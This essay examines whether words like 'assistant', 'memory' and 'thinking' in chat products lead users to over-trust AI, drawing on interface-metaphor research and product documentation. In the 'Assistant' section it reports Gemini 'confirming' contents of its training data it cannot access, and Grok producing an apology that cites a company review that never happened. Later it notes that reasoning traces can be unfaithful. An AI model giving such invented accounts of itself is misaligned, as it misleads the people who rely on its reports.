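# Human-like metaphors in chat assistants: do "assistant", "memory" and "thinking" lead users to over-trust AI?

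## Interface metaphors, trust and calibration

Chat assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are programs that answer requests in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which are systems trained on enormous amounts of text to generate new text. Much of the vocabulary in their interfaces originally described people, including the word "assistant" itself.

Paying users of ChatGPT have a "Thinking slider" with settings from Instant up to Pro, depending on the subscription. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, these settings determine "how much ChatGPT thinks". Free users get a single option, "Think", for harder questions. In Claude, a section headed "Thinking" appears above the reply, and users can click it to open what Anthropic describes as a summary of Claude's thought process. Both products also have a Memory setting. Users can ask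 ChatGPT what it remembers or ask it to forget something, although OpenAI warns in *Memory in ChatGPT* that the feature does not keep everything. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude's memory is on by default for free users and individual subscribers, so they may see the word without having asked for the feature.

Do the words "assistant", "memory" and "thinking" lead people to trust chat assistants more than their reliability warrants? Would it help to localise these words, adapting them to a user's language and culture rather than just translating them?

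Some critics are sure that human-like terms do harm. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) report in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* that Emily Tucker, who directs a privacy centre at Georgetown Law, announced a plan in 2022 to stop using even the term "artificial intelligence", because the public would assume that the technology could do more than it can. That may be right, but a borrowed word doesn't necessarily mislead people. "Memory" has named a piece of computer hardware for decades, and it seems unlikely that the word makes people over-trust memory chips. Whether a particular term misleads users has to be tested, and the tests must distinguish between things that people usually group together as "trusting AI".

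### How an interface metaphor works

Designers use an interface metaphor to present what a computer does as a familiar thing or role. *User-Interface Metaphors in Theory and Practice* (Barr, 2003) defines it as a device for explaining part of a system "by asserting its similarity to another concept or thing already familiar" to the user. *Metaphor in UX Design* (Nielsen, 2025) breaks it into a source that people know, a target inside the computer that they don't, and a mapping from one to the other.

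Take the desktop. The source is an office (Barr thinks "office metaphor" would be the better name) and the target is a system for storing and retrieving data. Sheets of paper map onto files, cardboard folders onto groups of files, and the trash can onto deletion. The point of all this is to let the user draw conclusions without reading a manual. Barr, following the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, calls these conclusions entailments and writes them out as small deductive arguments. For the trash can, one would go like this:

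1. Deleting a file is putting it in a trash can.
2. A person can take something back out of a trash can until somebody empties it.
3. So a person can take a deleted file back until somebody empties the trash.

The conclusion is true of most desktop software. But the second premise can be any fact about real offices, and many of the resulting conclusions are false. For example, someone who knows that cardboard folders fill up could wrongly conclude that folders on a screen do too. On the original Macintosh, users ejected a floppy disk by dragging it to the trash, and anyone who reasoned from real trash cans had reason to fear losing the disk's contents. Nielsen counts this among the famous failures of interface design, and eject buttons and commands later replaced the gesture.

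The conclusions users draw from a metaphor make up much of their mental model, their working idea of how the system operates, and a wrong model can lead to mistakes. Barr cites a study of people learning to use a text editor in which mismatched metaphors accounted for 62 of 105 errors, or 59%. These were beginners at a time when people came to word processing from typewriters. Barr also points out that a new metaphor becomes conventional once its users largely agree on which of its implications hold. For example, hardly anybody expects a computer document to be made of paper.

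"Memory" does not seem to have a settled meaning in chat assistants. Anthropic stores Claude's memory as a set of separate topics, while OpenAI offers a continually updated summary alongside an older list of individual items. These differences, between products and even within one, make it hard for users to agree on what the word implies.

The older evidence about desktops is also an imperfect guide to assistants, because users tend to discover their false conclusions about a desktop. The disk pops out with its contents intact, or they look for a command that isn't there. A false conclusion about an assistant may concern the quality of its answers, and can be harder to discover because a wrong answer can look just like a right one. Nielsen lists software that acts like a human assistant among the successful metaphors, but counts Clippy, the animated helper in Microsoft's Office 97, among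 the failures, partly because it "overpromises competence". Nielsen expects such promises to frustrate users, but users who accept a wrong answer haven't noticed anything to be frustrated by.

### Icon, index and symbol

The case for localisation rests on the idea that some signs mean different things to different communities. The usual terms for this come from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who distinguished three ways a sign can stand for something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce's Theory of Signs*, an icon works by likeness, as a portrait does. An index works by a causal or physical connection, as smoke does for fire and a molehill does for moles. A symbol works by convention or habit. The words "man" and "homme" don't resemble a man, so people have to learn the connection.

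(Software designers call any small picture on a screen an icon. Peirce's term is narrower.)

Peirce came to suspect that pure icons and pure indices were hard, perhaps impossible, to find, and interface signs support this. A picture of a trash can is iconic because it looks like a trash can, but only to people who have seen one of that shape, and its link to deleting data is a convention. The "Thinking" line in a chat product is also mixed. Insofar as it appears because the model is running, it is an index of computation, much as smoke is an index of fire. Any suggestion that the computation resembles human thought comes from the word, which is a symbol.

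A sign is culturally symbolic when its meaning depends on conventions that a particular community has learned. Barr's example is an image of a bidet, which a designer might safely use in software for France but which many Americans would recognise less readily. Researchers have looked for such differences in how people from different countries understand on-screen desktops and libraries. The words "assistant", "memory" and "thinking" are entirely symbolic, so a translator has to replace them, and each possible replacement has its own associations. Localisers have to consider those associations, but this doesn't show that the choice of word affects how much anyone trusts the answers.

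### Words about the system, and the system itself

Inie and colleagues distinguish human-like presentation "by description" from presentation "by design". Description is the language that journalists, advertisers and makers use about a system, such as saying that it "remembers" or "thinks". Design is what the makers build in, such as a human name, a voice or a chatty style of reply. The two can overlap, since a "Thinking" label is a description that users see inside the product, perhaps during a wait and next to a moving graphic. An experiment that adds or removes the whole display cannot show which of these elements mattered.

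Makers and writers may design or describe a system in human terms, whereas anthropomorphism is the user's attribution of human qualities to it. Inie and colleagues use separate terms for the two, which is useful because either can occur without the other. People attribute moods to cars and printers that nobody has presented as human, and a user can read the word "memory" on a settings page and think only of data storage.

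Nor is anthropomorphism the same as trust. People regard salesmen as fully human.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust here means a user's attitude that a system will give good answers. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate their agreement with statements. Reliance is whether the user then accepts, checks or rejects an answer. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, make the same distinction between attitude and behaviour, but their data cover only behaviour. They used a language model to classify users' next messages in a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT and other assistants. In 28.7% of the 368,644 exchanges where a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation, the user questioned or disputed it. Biswas and Lin count the rest, where the user carried on with no visible objection, as acceptance.

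The logs can't show whether that is too much acceptance, because they don't record which answers were correct, what the user looked up elsewhere, or what the user privately thought.

Users over-trust a system when they trust it more than its reliability on the task warrants. In their behaviour, this appears as over-reliance, which means accepting wrong answers. Trust or reliance is well calibrated when it matches the system's actual reliability. Measuring calibration in behaviour requires two rates: how often users accept right answers and how often they reject wrong ones. Researchers need to know which answers are right to calculate both rates.

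Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong, and two users, Ana and Ben, each decide which to accept.

| Invented example | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 65 of 70 (93%) | 65 of 70 (93%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 25 of 30 (83%) | 10 of 30 (33%) |
| All answers accepted | 90 | 75 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 72% | 87% |

Ana and Ben benefit equally when the assistant is right. When it is wrong, Ana accepts its answer two and a half times as often as Ben does. Of the answers Ana ends up with, 72% are correct, only slightly more than the 70% she would get by accepting every answer unread.

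Now suppose a researcher asks both of them how far they trust the assistant, and both choose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. They have used the same system and may well have the same general opinion of it. They might even both estimate, correctly, that it is right 70% of the time. But they differ in which answers they accept, perhaps because Ben knows the subject better or looks things up. A single rating of the whole system doesn't measure that difference, so a careful user and a credulous one can give the same rating.

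A count of accepted answers is not much better. Ben accepts 75, but so would someone who accepted 45 right answers and all 30 wrong ones. A drop in acceptance is not always an improvement either, because a user who rejects everything accepts no wrong answers but gets no use out of the assistant. If new wording cut Ana's acceptance of wrong answers from 25 to 10, her calibration would improve only if she still accepted most of the 65 right ones.

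### From word to wrong answer

The worry about human-like words is that they change what users believe about the system, that these beliefs raise users' trust, and that the higher trust leads users to accept wrong answers. Inie and colleagues find the later steps of this argument in a good deal of critical writing, where the claim is that human-like presentation produces misplaced trust, which leads to over-reliance.

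In a hypothetical case, a user mentions a penicillin allergy to a chat assistant in March and asks it about a sore throat in October. Because the product has a "memory", the user believes it has kept the allergy on file and trusts that its advice takes the allergy into account. The user therefore accepts its suggestion to ask for amoxicillin, which is a penicillin.

The chain can also fail at any step. The user might think Memory is a storage setting, like the one on a phone, and repeat the allergy to be safe. Or the user might believe the allergy is saved but still consider a chatbot a poor source of medical advice. Someone who trusts the advice completely may still ask a pharmacist because a mistake would be serious. Acceptance can also rise without trust. Biswas and Lin draw on research that treats checking as a choice people weigh against time and effort. A hurried person may accept an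 answer they half doubt.

So evidence for one link does not establish the next, and even if every link is real, the overall effect can be very small. In a simple linear model where the word acts only through this chain, the standardised effects multiply, so three links of 0.3 each (again, invented numbers) would give an overall effect of 0.027, too small for most experiments to detect.

Few studies trace the whole path from an interface's wording to users' acceptance of wrong answers. Inie and colleagues asked people which of two fictitious products they would be more likely to trust. This fairly tests whether words change stated trust, but the products did not exist, so participants had no output to accept or reject. Inie and colleagues also describe an experiment by Vollmer and colleagues that did measure acceptance of wrong answers. Children aged seven to nine tended to repeat the wrong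 answers that a group of robots gave unanimously on a simple visual task. But the robots had bodies and acted as a group, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a label on a screen.

Localisation changes the word and so perhaps what users believe about the system. A translation of "assistant" that evokes a loyal and competent secretary more vividly than the English does would be good localisation by the usual standards, but it might well make over-trust worse. To show that a local wording helps, researchers would have to give speakers of that language the same right and wrong answers under each wording and count how many of each kind they accept.

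## Studies of older interfaces: how culture changes what a metaphor means

Researchers who compared older interfaces across cultures mostly asked whether people who know different offices, libraries and cafés understand the same picture on a screen. That is an easier question than whether wording adapted to a local culture stops people from accepting wrong answers. People often misunderstood the picture, at least at first, but the studies were small and culture was not always the reason.

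### An office in California

The desktop metaphor took shape at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto in the 1970s. *Designing Interactions* describes the idea as circulating there at the time, and credits David Canfield Smith with an office metaphor in his 1975 doctoral thesis. Smith later helped design the Star, a computer that Xerox announced in 1981. *The Star User Interface* (1982), by Smith, Irby and colleagues, explains that the designers made electronic counterparts of paper, folders, file cabinets, mail boxes and calculators so that users could apply what they already knew. To file a document, for example, the user moved its picture onto a picture of a file drawer. The designers hoped this would reduce training, and they report that their first experiences with users confirmed it.

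Xerox was selling to office professionals. *The Xerox Star*, a later retrospective, lists what the designers thought these customers would need: programs for documents, business graphics, tables, personal databases and electronic mail. Apple then brought the desktop to its Lisa computer, whose interface was the direct ancestor of the Macintosh's. Perkins, Keller and Ludolph (1997) recall in *Inventing the Lisa User Interface* that Apple's team tried a desktop with icons in 1980, dropped it, and came back to it during four years of work.

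The folder and the file drawer made sense for the people Xerox had in mind, but offices differ. Duncker (2002), in *Cross-Cultural Usability of the Library Metaphor*, points out that the folder on the screen is an American one, a stiff paper folder with a small tab, kept in a drawer. European and Japanese offices tend to use lever arch files, which stand upright on a shelf with a large label on the spine. People can find a file on the shelf by recognising its label, but when folders are in a closed drawer they have to recall where the right one is. Duncker's other example is the North American country mailbox, with its little flag, used as a sign for new email. That picture may mean very little to people whose post comes to the door or waits at a post office.

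### Santini's case for translating the whole interface

These are observations about furniture and stationery. Santini (2018), in *Semiotic Internationalization and Localization of Computer Programs*, turns them into a general argument, and it is the most explicit scholarly statement that computing's founding metaphors are culturally symbolic. Companies that localise software usually translate the text and leave the pictures and the underlying metaphor alone. Santini thinks this practice rests on three assumptions, all of them doubtful:

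1. The pictures look like office things, so people can recognise them without help.
2. Actions in the office match actions in the program, one for one.
3. The user knows offices.

Santini argues against the first assumption using the toolbar of an ordinary word processor. The icon for a new document is a white rectangle with a folded corner, which people see as a sheet of paper once somebody has told them to. The icon for saving is a floppy disk, which has almost disappeared. The folder icon has a tab, which real folders in Europe almost never have. Apple made the folder blue, so it looked less like a real manila folder, and it still worked. Santini concludes that people identify the folder by how it differs from the icons around it, much as they identify a word.

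The second assumption fails because the program's actions often have no office equivalent. Nobody "opens" a sheet of paper to write on it, or "saves" it afterwards. In a police station, opening a file on a case means starting a new one, which on a computer is called creating a file. Folders on a screen can hold other folders, but cardboard folders don't fit well inside each other because they are all about the same size. Santini suggests that boxes might be a better metaphor for people who don't work in offices, because people put all sorts of things in boxes, including smaller boxes.

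Santini challenges the third assumption with a memory of teaching basic computing to adults who had never used a computer. None of them had worked in an office, and they did not recognise one on the screen. After a slower start, some found it easier to type commands, which use no metaphor.

If all this is right, localisers should be able to change the metaphor as well as the words. Santini proposes that programmers write a core of abstract operations and let localisers attach different metaphors to it. One version of a word processor might have a "new document" command, while another might show a stack of paper from which the user takes a sheet. Colours, layout and icons would vary too. This would be expensive and would need people trained in both programming and anthropology. The versions would not necessarily follow national borders. Santini remarks that American and French office workers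 have more in common with each other than an American office worker has with an American ten-year-old.

The attack on the first two assumptions is persuasive, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Santini draws. To show how pictures turn into symbols, Santini compares icons with the letter A, which began as a drawing of an ox's head. But people write hundreds of languages with that letter, and publishers don't redraw it for different cultures. A purely conventional sign can work in many countries, as long as people there have learned the convention. Santini's only evidence about whether users have learned it is the class of adults, with no count and no comparison group. Those learners lacked office experience, and their nationality is irrelevant to the example.

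### Testing the library and the campus

Duncker studied how eight Māori students and nine Pākehā students (New Zealanders of European origin) used digital libraries, which are online collections that borrow the catalogues, journals and subject headings of a library building. The students worked through searching and browsing tasks in three such libraries at the University of Waikato.

All the Māori students completed the searches, though they took longer. They had more trouble browsing. When asked to find out what types of documents the libraries held and on what subjects, six of the eight began with the search engine, which was no use for this. One of them kept trying it and finally gave up. The other five looked for another way and typically fell silent in front of the screen. In one exchange that Duncker calls typical, the student pointed uncertainly at a link to journals and proceedings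 but did not know what those were. After an explanation, the students carried on.

Duncker then asked about seven library terms, including "serials", "volumes" and "subject headings". Six of the eight Māori students had difficulty with at least five of them. The nine Pākehā students had the most trouble with "serials", which three of them found difficult.

The interviews and observations that went with the experiment revealed another problem, which has little to do with knowing the terms. In Māori tradition the counterpart of a library is a person, whom the tribe selects to memorise its knowledge in detail, use it for the tribe's good and pass it on. Genealogies are central to this knowledge and are sacred, so many Māori feel strongly that a public library should not hold them at all. Some readers had torn the genealogy pages out of a book of tribal history. To these users, the word "library"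 implies that everything is open to everybody, which they find unwelcome but the designers probably regarded as a virtue.

It is harder to say how much culture contributed to the difference in the tasks. Most of the Māori students were between twenty-five and pension age, and many had not used computers when they were young. Their computer class had taught them to search but not to browse. Duncker expects the same difficulties for anybody who knows little about how Western libraries organise their material, which would include many Europeans.

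Evers, Kukulska-Hulme and Jones (1999), in *Cross-Cultural Understanding of Interface Design*, tested the virtual campus on the homepage of DirectED, a Canadian company that offered web courses. The campus was a drawing of ten buildings joined by paths. Sixteen people (six Dutch, four English, four Sri Lankan and two Japanese) said what they thought each building was and what they expected to find behind it.

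Five of the six Dutch participants expected "Café Chat" to be a place to have a drink, presumably because a Dutch café is like a pub. Half of the English participants expected to talk to other people over the internet. "Faculty" made the English participants think of school subjects or a headmaster, and the Dutch ones think of buildings, since the Dutch word *faculteit* can mean either a university department or its building. The link led to online support, which surprised people. One participant believed throughout that the site was about jobs, working abroad or business trips.

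A good translator could have prevented some of these mistakes without changing the drawing. Others look like the result of bad design. The library and the bookstore were both drawn as piles of books, and the computer lab stood for a place while "Faculty" stood for people. The groups also differed in more than nationality. The English and Dutch participants were at secondary school, while the Sri Lankans were professionals visiting the Open University in England. Many participants had never been to a university campus.

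The finding that most interested Evers and colleagues did not depend on nationality. Some participants thought the site was about a real university, and a few of them expected to find a menu behind the café icon. Others thought it described an internet course, and they predicted more accurately what was behind the icons. Participants' idea of the whole site seemed to affect how they interpreted each part.

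Ten years later, Rızvanoğlu and Öztürk's *Cross-Cultural Understanding of the Dual Structure of Metaphorical Icons* (2009) used questionnaires and interviews to study how a larger group of 68 students understood the icons on a French e-learning site that also used a campus metaphor. The study treated each icon as two units, an image and a label. The Turkish and French students differed in how they understood the icons, and the analysis concentrates on places where the metaphor was inconsistent.

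Separating image from label matters for localisation because a misread label needs a better translation, while a misread image needs a new drawing. Neither will help much if users don't know what a campus is. But even this study can't fully separate culture from language, since its hypothesis was that both real-world experience and language experience affect understanding.

### A department store and a garden

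If foreign metaphors confuse people, local ones ought to help. Two experiments with Taiwanese interfaces tested this and came to opposite conclusions.

In one study, researchers built a web shop around the culture of a Taiwanese department store. They concluded that a culturally dependent metaphor, used appropriately, can improve how people browse and search.

The other study used a traditional Chinese garden as its metaphor. In *Cross-Cultural Interface Design and the Classroom-Learning Environment in Taiwan*, Chang and Su (2012) gave 148 pupils at one school a computer-based lesson about viruses, with the same Chinese text for everyone. The control group used the standard interface, adapted from an American biology disc. The other three groups used elements of a garden interface that earlier researchers had designed for Chinese users and reported good results with. One group got only the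 garden's icons, another only its layout, and the third got both. The pupils studied for 40 minutes, then took a test and filled in a questionnaire.

The garden made no significant difference to pupils' test scores, their satisfaction with the interface, or how efficient they thought it was. The control group had the highest average score, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Pupils did not prefer the garden to the conventional design, and at least half of each group were neutral on whether the garden conveyed their culture better.

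Chang and Su suggest two reasons. First, the pupils were aged 15 to 19 and knew traditional gardens mainly from classrooms, books, films and tourist trips, much as Western teenagers do. Second, 93% of them had a computer at home, so the Western style of interface had become their "native computer culture" and the garden was the foreign element. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment tested neither. Chang and Su also concede that the pupils had very little time to get used to the new design.

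The two results can be reconciled by looking at how well each metaphor fits its task. People shop in department stores, so what they know about them is useful in a web shop. Knowledge of gardens is much less clearly useful for finding one's way through a lesson on viruses. The garden is a national symbol, but a metaphor needs a source that its users know from experience and that resembles the task. By Santini's own standard of familiarity, the garden was a poor choice for these pupils. The experiment is therefore evidence against localising with emblems of a culture, but it provides less evidence about localising with things that people in that culture use.

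### Learning a metaphor as a convention

The idea of a native computer culture suggests a broader objection, that people may learn what the icons do without needing to know where they came from.

Xerox's own tests support this. According to *Human Factors Testing in the Design of Xerox's 8010 'Star' Office Workstation* (1983), four designers each drew a set of 17 icons, and the testers showed each set to five people. In the three sets without labels, people misinterpreted about 25% of the icons at first sight. One person thought the "Group" icon in one set showed cemetery plots, for purging information. The testers then gave the participants the names and short descriptions and had them match these to the pictures. When participants later saw a name and had to say whether the icon that appeared was the right one, the four sets showed no significant differences, so even a misleading picture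 could work after a short explanation.

That test had only 20 participants and did not compare cultures, but the same thing happens in the comparative studies. Duncker's participants managed to browse once they knew what journals and proceedings were. One Māori student, who would rather have failed assignments than enter the university library alone, said that after a friend's explanation "it was really easy". Chang and Su mention that Japanese users became so accustomed to word processors based on the Western typewriter, a machine people in Japan had seldom used, that localised programs felt awkward.

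Santini has heard this objection at professional meetings, phrased as "why bother?", and answers that if users should do the adapting, companies might as well leave everything in English and skip translation. I don't think the comparison holds, because learning English takes years, while Xerox's participants learned 17 icons in one session.

Duncker makes the fairer point that an unsuitable metaphor leaves users to translate between cultures, and this work falls to the users whose culture is furthest from the designers'.

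Interface conventions can also spread between cultures. Design guides used to warn against icons of hands, because gestures mean different things in different places. MultiLingual's *Icons* describes research by the software company Oracle which found that the vast majority of users worldwide accept thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons, and suggests that Facebook and the use of English in business may have helped. But SAP's *Meanings of Metaphors and Symbols*, a guide for designers of business software, still tells them to avoid mailboxes and the thumbs-up, which it lists as an insult in Australia, Iran, Afghanistan and Nigeria. It does allow a cog for settings, which it says people know globally. A cog doesn't look like a setting, so its meaning depends almost entirely on convention.

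In the Oracle research, users accept an icon if they don't object to it. They could accept it without understanding it, and neither acceptance nor understanding would show that they trust the software.

### From understanding objects to trusting an assistant

The comparative studies looked at whether people understood the icons, completed their tasks, learned the material or liked the interface. None set out to measure trust. The library and campus studies were also tiny, with 17 and 16 participants. The campus study had only two Japanese participants, so one person's answer moves the Japanese result by 50 percentage points.

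Some research on online shopping examined culture and trust together but didn't test interface metaphors. In *Cultural Influences on Consumer Interactions in the Context of Electronic Commerce*, Siala argues that experienced internet users find a reputable shop with good security more trustworthy than one with a religious design, while novices trust an online shop as they would a physical one. If so, experience with the technology may matter more than a familiar cultural cue.

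Duncker's experiment came closest to observing over-reliance, though by accident. One of the digital libraries had two search buttons, and the wrong one produced implausible results. Four Māori students pressed it and noticed nothing wrong, while two Pākehā students who pressed it noticed the problem and discarded the results. Six people are far too few to support a conclusion about culture, especially when the groups differed in age and computer experience. The problem also came from the buttons rather than the library metaphor. But a study of over-trust needs to record this kind of behaviour.

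The questionnaire in the same experiment suggests that rating scales can give a misleading measure of trust. The Māori students, including those who had visibly struggled, gave the most positive answer possible to every question. Duncker learned from later interviews that they would not give direct negative feedback. A trust scale might well have made them look like the most trusting users in the experiment.

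Some of these findings probably apply to chat assistants. Users interpret any metaphor through what they know about its source, and human roles differ between communities just as filing systems do. A Māori keeper of knowledge, for instance, has duties to the tribe that a librarian does not. The campus study also suggests that whether users see a chat product as software or as something more like a colleague could affect how they read "memory" and "thinking", though this is a guess based on 16 people looking at a map.

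Santini hoped that conversation, which every culture has, could serve as a universal metaphor, an abstract layer beneath local ones. Chat assistants instead put the conversation itself on the screen and give the other speaker a role. Santini sees culture even in how a conversation is displayed. In Santini's account, WhatsApp's two facing columns of messages present a chat as a meeting of opposites, and people used to talking in a circle might prefer something else.

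People misread the folder and campus metaphors because they didn't know real folders and campuses well enough, so a metaphor based on something more familiar could help. A more familiar word would not fix the problem with "memory", because users already know what it is like for a person to remember something and may apply too much of that knowledge to the software.

The speed at which people learn icons is also weak evidence of how quickly they would learn what an assistant's "memory" leaves out, because mistakes about an assistant are harder to notice. Xerox's testers could tell participants what each picture meant, and anyone can click on a folder to see what it does.

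## Conceptual analysis: what "assistant", "memory" and "thinking" name and suggest

"Assistant", "memory" and "thinking" each name a real mechanism, but only some of what people know about human assistants, memories and thoughts applies to these mechanisms. To find out which conclusions about a chat assistant are false, users usually have to read the makers' documentation, which is more exact than the labels on the screen.

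### "Assistant"

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to imitate many characters during pre-training, as it learns to predict how documents such as books, code and forum conversations continue, and that further training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. When a user types a question, the software presents it to the model as part of a dialogue between a User and an Assistant, and the model generates the Assistant's next turn.

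OpenAI (2024) used the word in the same way in an early version of its rules for model behaviour, where "assistant" means the one participant in a conversation whose role the model is designed to play. The word therefore names a role as well as a kind of product, and renaming the product would not change the role. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a company post about the same research, describes human-like behaviour as the default result of training. Anthropic adds that it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that is not human-like.

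"Assistant" can mean a personal assistant, who works for the person giving the instructions, or a shop assistant, who helps customers but works for the shop. A translator may have to choose between the two. OpenAI's models are closer to the shop assistant. The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's current rules for how its models should behave, lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among the company's goals. When instructions conflict, OpenAI wants the model to put the company's first, then those of the developer who built the product, then the user's. Users and developers can override most of the guidelines, so in ordinary use the model generally does what the user asks.

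The word "assistant" has mixed implications for competence. Employers expect to check a junior assistant's work, so users who took the word literally might check more. But people also expect a decent assistant not to answer confidently without some basis. *Social Misattributions in Conversations with Large Language Models*, by Ferrario, Termine and Facchini, describes how this second expectation can go wrong. It uses the term "social misattribution" for crediting a speaker with a role that requires abilities the speaker lacks, because the conversation made it seem that the speaker had them.

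Their example is a good entomology teacher whose school assigns him a course on the history of music. He is an amateur clarinetist and has read a few books over the summer. Because his pupils already respect him and his vague answers sound credible, they take him for an expert. Their mistake is reasonable, because in entomology his confident manner was good evidence that he knew the subject. A chat assistant can use the same fluent manner on every subject, including ones where its answers are poor.

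Other philosophers, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, proposed in 2023 that seeing a chatbot as playing a role could protect users from anthropomorphism, presumably because people don't have to credit an actor with the character's qualities. Ferrario and colleagues reply that engaging with the role is how misattributions arise. The disagreement is over whether users keep in mind that the chatbot is playing a role. Users can forget this more easily than a theatre audience can, because they take part in the scene and receive advice that they may act on.

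The role also suggests that an assistant knows what it has done and will admit what it doesn't know. Ball (2026), in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, describes two cases in which professionals seem to have relied on this. Lawyers suing Google for copyright infringement cited a reply in which its Gemini model "confirmed" that its training data included *The Fifth Season*, a novel by N. K. Jemisin. A person generally knows whether they have read a book. A model has no access to its training texts once training is over, so its answer is very weak evidence either way. (The lawyers said they also had word-for-word passages, which are much better evidence.)

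In the other case, news organisations reported that xAI's chatbot Grok had apologised for generating sexualised images of girls and that the company was fixing its safeguards. xAI had made no such statement. A user had asked Grok for a "heartfelt apology", and Grok generated one that mentioned a review at xAI. A human assistant who wrote that would normally have heard about a review. Two incidents can't show how often this happens, but these involved reporters and lawyers, who are supposed to check their sources.

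### "Memory"

Chat products produce the effect of memory by storing text and using it again later:

1. The product saves text about the user, either during a chat or afterwards.
2. In a later chat, software selects the saved text, or passages from old chats, that seem relevant.
3. The software places this text in the model's input along with the user's new message.
4. The model generates a reply from everything in its input.

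Products differ mostly in how they carry out the first two steps. In the older ChatGPT system, the model writes short entries using a tool called "bio". Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced this tool in the records of 80 users in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*. In the newer system, a background process goes over many past conversations and rewrites the stored text. OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives this process another name borrowed from people. Claude saves topics while the user chats. On paid plans, it can also search old conversations, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

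None of these steps changes the model itself, so a user can switch Memory off and keep using the same model. Training does change a model. OpenAI may use people's chats to improve its models, but a separate setting controls this, so turning Memory off does not stop it. When someone says that ChatGPT "remembers" both a famous novel and their dog's name, its knowledge of the novel usually comes from training and the dog's name from a stored note.

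OpenAI illustrates stored memory with an example. A traveller tells ChatGPT that they are in Singapore and need somewhere to have dinner that night. Later, back home in California, they ask for take-out that is still open. In the bad version, the reply states that it is about 5:19 on Sunday morning in Singapore and recommends places there that deliver around the clock, because the stored note was correct when saved but has not been updated since. In the good version, the background process has changed the note to say that the trip is over, and the reply lists restaurants near the user's home.

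A friend might forget the trip, but would be unlikely to remember it and think it was still going on months later. People know that trips end, so they update what they know about each other without trying. ChatGPT's stored text needs a process to update it, and OpenAI built one because saved notes kept becoming outdated.

The penicillin allergy from the earlier example can get lost at any of the four steps. The product might never save it. It might save the allergy but not select it when the user asks about a sore throat, perhaps because the question doesn't mention medicines. Or the model might suggest amoxicillin even with the note in its input. In each case, the user sees a normal, fluent reply.

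Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* lists scores OpenAI has published for ChatGPT's memory. Factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, following the user's preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy as time passes rose from 52.2% to 75.1%. These are large improvements, but in tests where a good answer depended on memory, the system still failed about one time in six on recalling facts and more than one time in four on preferences. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* advises people to use saved memories for anything they want ChatGPT to keep in mind at all times, rather than trusting it to pick the detail up from old chats.

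Some expectations from human memory hold up fairly well. Human memory is also selective and sometimes wrong. People don't have to ask a friend to remember what they say, and users rarely ask ChatGPT to. Dash and colleagues found an explicit request behind only 4% of 2,050 saved entries, though they searched for words such as "remember" and "note that" and may have missed requests phrased differently. They judged 84% of the entries to be directly grounded in what the user had said.

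Other expectations fail, and they fail differently in the two products, according to the help pages of OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Expectation from human memory | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| A friend will probably remember an allergy | May save it, but does not keep every detail | Does not save health topics unless the user turns this on |
| A friend can say what they remember | Shows a summary that may leave details out | Lists all saved topics in the settings |
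| A friend knows the same things wherever they meet | Lets the user start a temporary chat without existing memories | Keeps a separate memory for each project |
| A friend can't forget on request | Can delete a saved memory, but the original chat remains | Can delete a topic, but deleting the original chat leaves the topic in place |

The products treat the allergy very differently. Claude leaves it out of memory by default, and shows a notice the first time it declines to save something sensitive. On a paid plan, a search of old chats might still find it. ChatGPT may well save it. Dash and colleagues found health information in the saved memories of 35% of their participants, although OpenAI's stated policy was not to store such information unless users asked. That figure is approximate, because they labelled the entries with a language model that agreed with human annotators only 74% of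 the time. Someone who switches products and assumes "memory" means the same thing in both could be wrong about whether their allergy is saved, which matters to their health.

### "Thinking"

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each new token depends on the text so far. When "thinking" is on, the model generates a reasoning trace before the answer. OpenAI, which at one point puts "think" in quotation marks in its developer documentation, says a trace can be anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens long.

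Anthropic's *Thinking* includes a small example, in which a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The text before the answer divides repeatedly and keeps the remainders:

- 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
- 462 = 3 × 147 + 21
- 147 = 7 × 21

The last division leaves no remainder, so the answer is 21. A model that had to answer immediately would have to get from the two large numbers to 21 in a single step. Once it has generated 147, that number is part of the text the next step depends on, and that step is an easy division. The trace serves the same purpose as the paper in long division. It also gives the model room to check a result or abandon an approach that isn't working.

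So part of the human comparison holds. Like people, models often do better on hard problems when they can work through them first.

It is much less safe to assume that the trace shows why the model gave its answer. A trace helps because later tokens can draw on it, but how they do so depends on computation inside the network, which the text need not describe correctly. Suppose a user asks which of two job offers to take and mentions leaning towards the first. The trace compares salary, commute and prospects, and the answer recommends the first job. The text would look the same whether the comparison produced the recommendation or the user's remark produced both.

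*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites evidence that traces are not faithful accounts of a model's computation, and demonstrations that a trace can help produce a correct answer without making sense to a reader. Traces can still be useful to users. Anyone can check the three divisions above, and they are correct whether or not the model relied on them. But checking the steps tests the written argument and reveals little about what happened inside the model.

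Users of the main commercial products usually see only a summary of the trace. Anthropic never shows the raw text. A different model writes the summary, and the model that answers the question doesn't receive it. Anthropic says these summaries preserve the key ideas, and they may well do so, but a user who opens the "Thinking" section is still reading one model's summary of another model's trace, which may itself be an unfaithful account of that model's reasoning.

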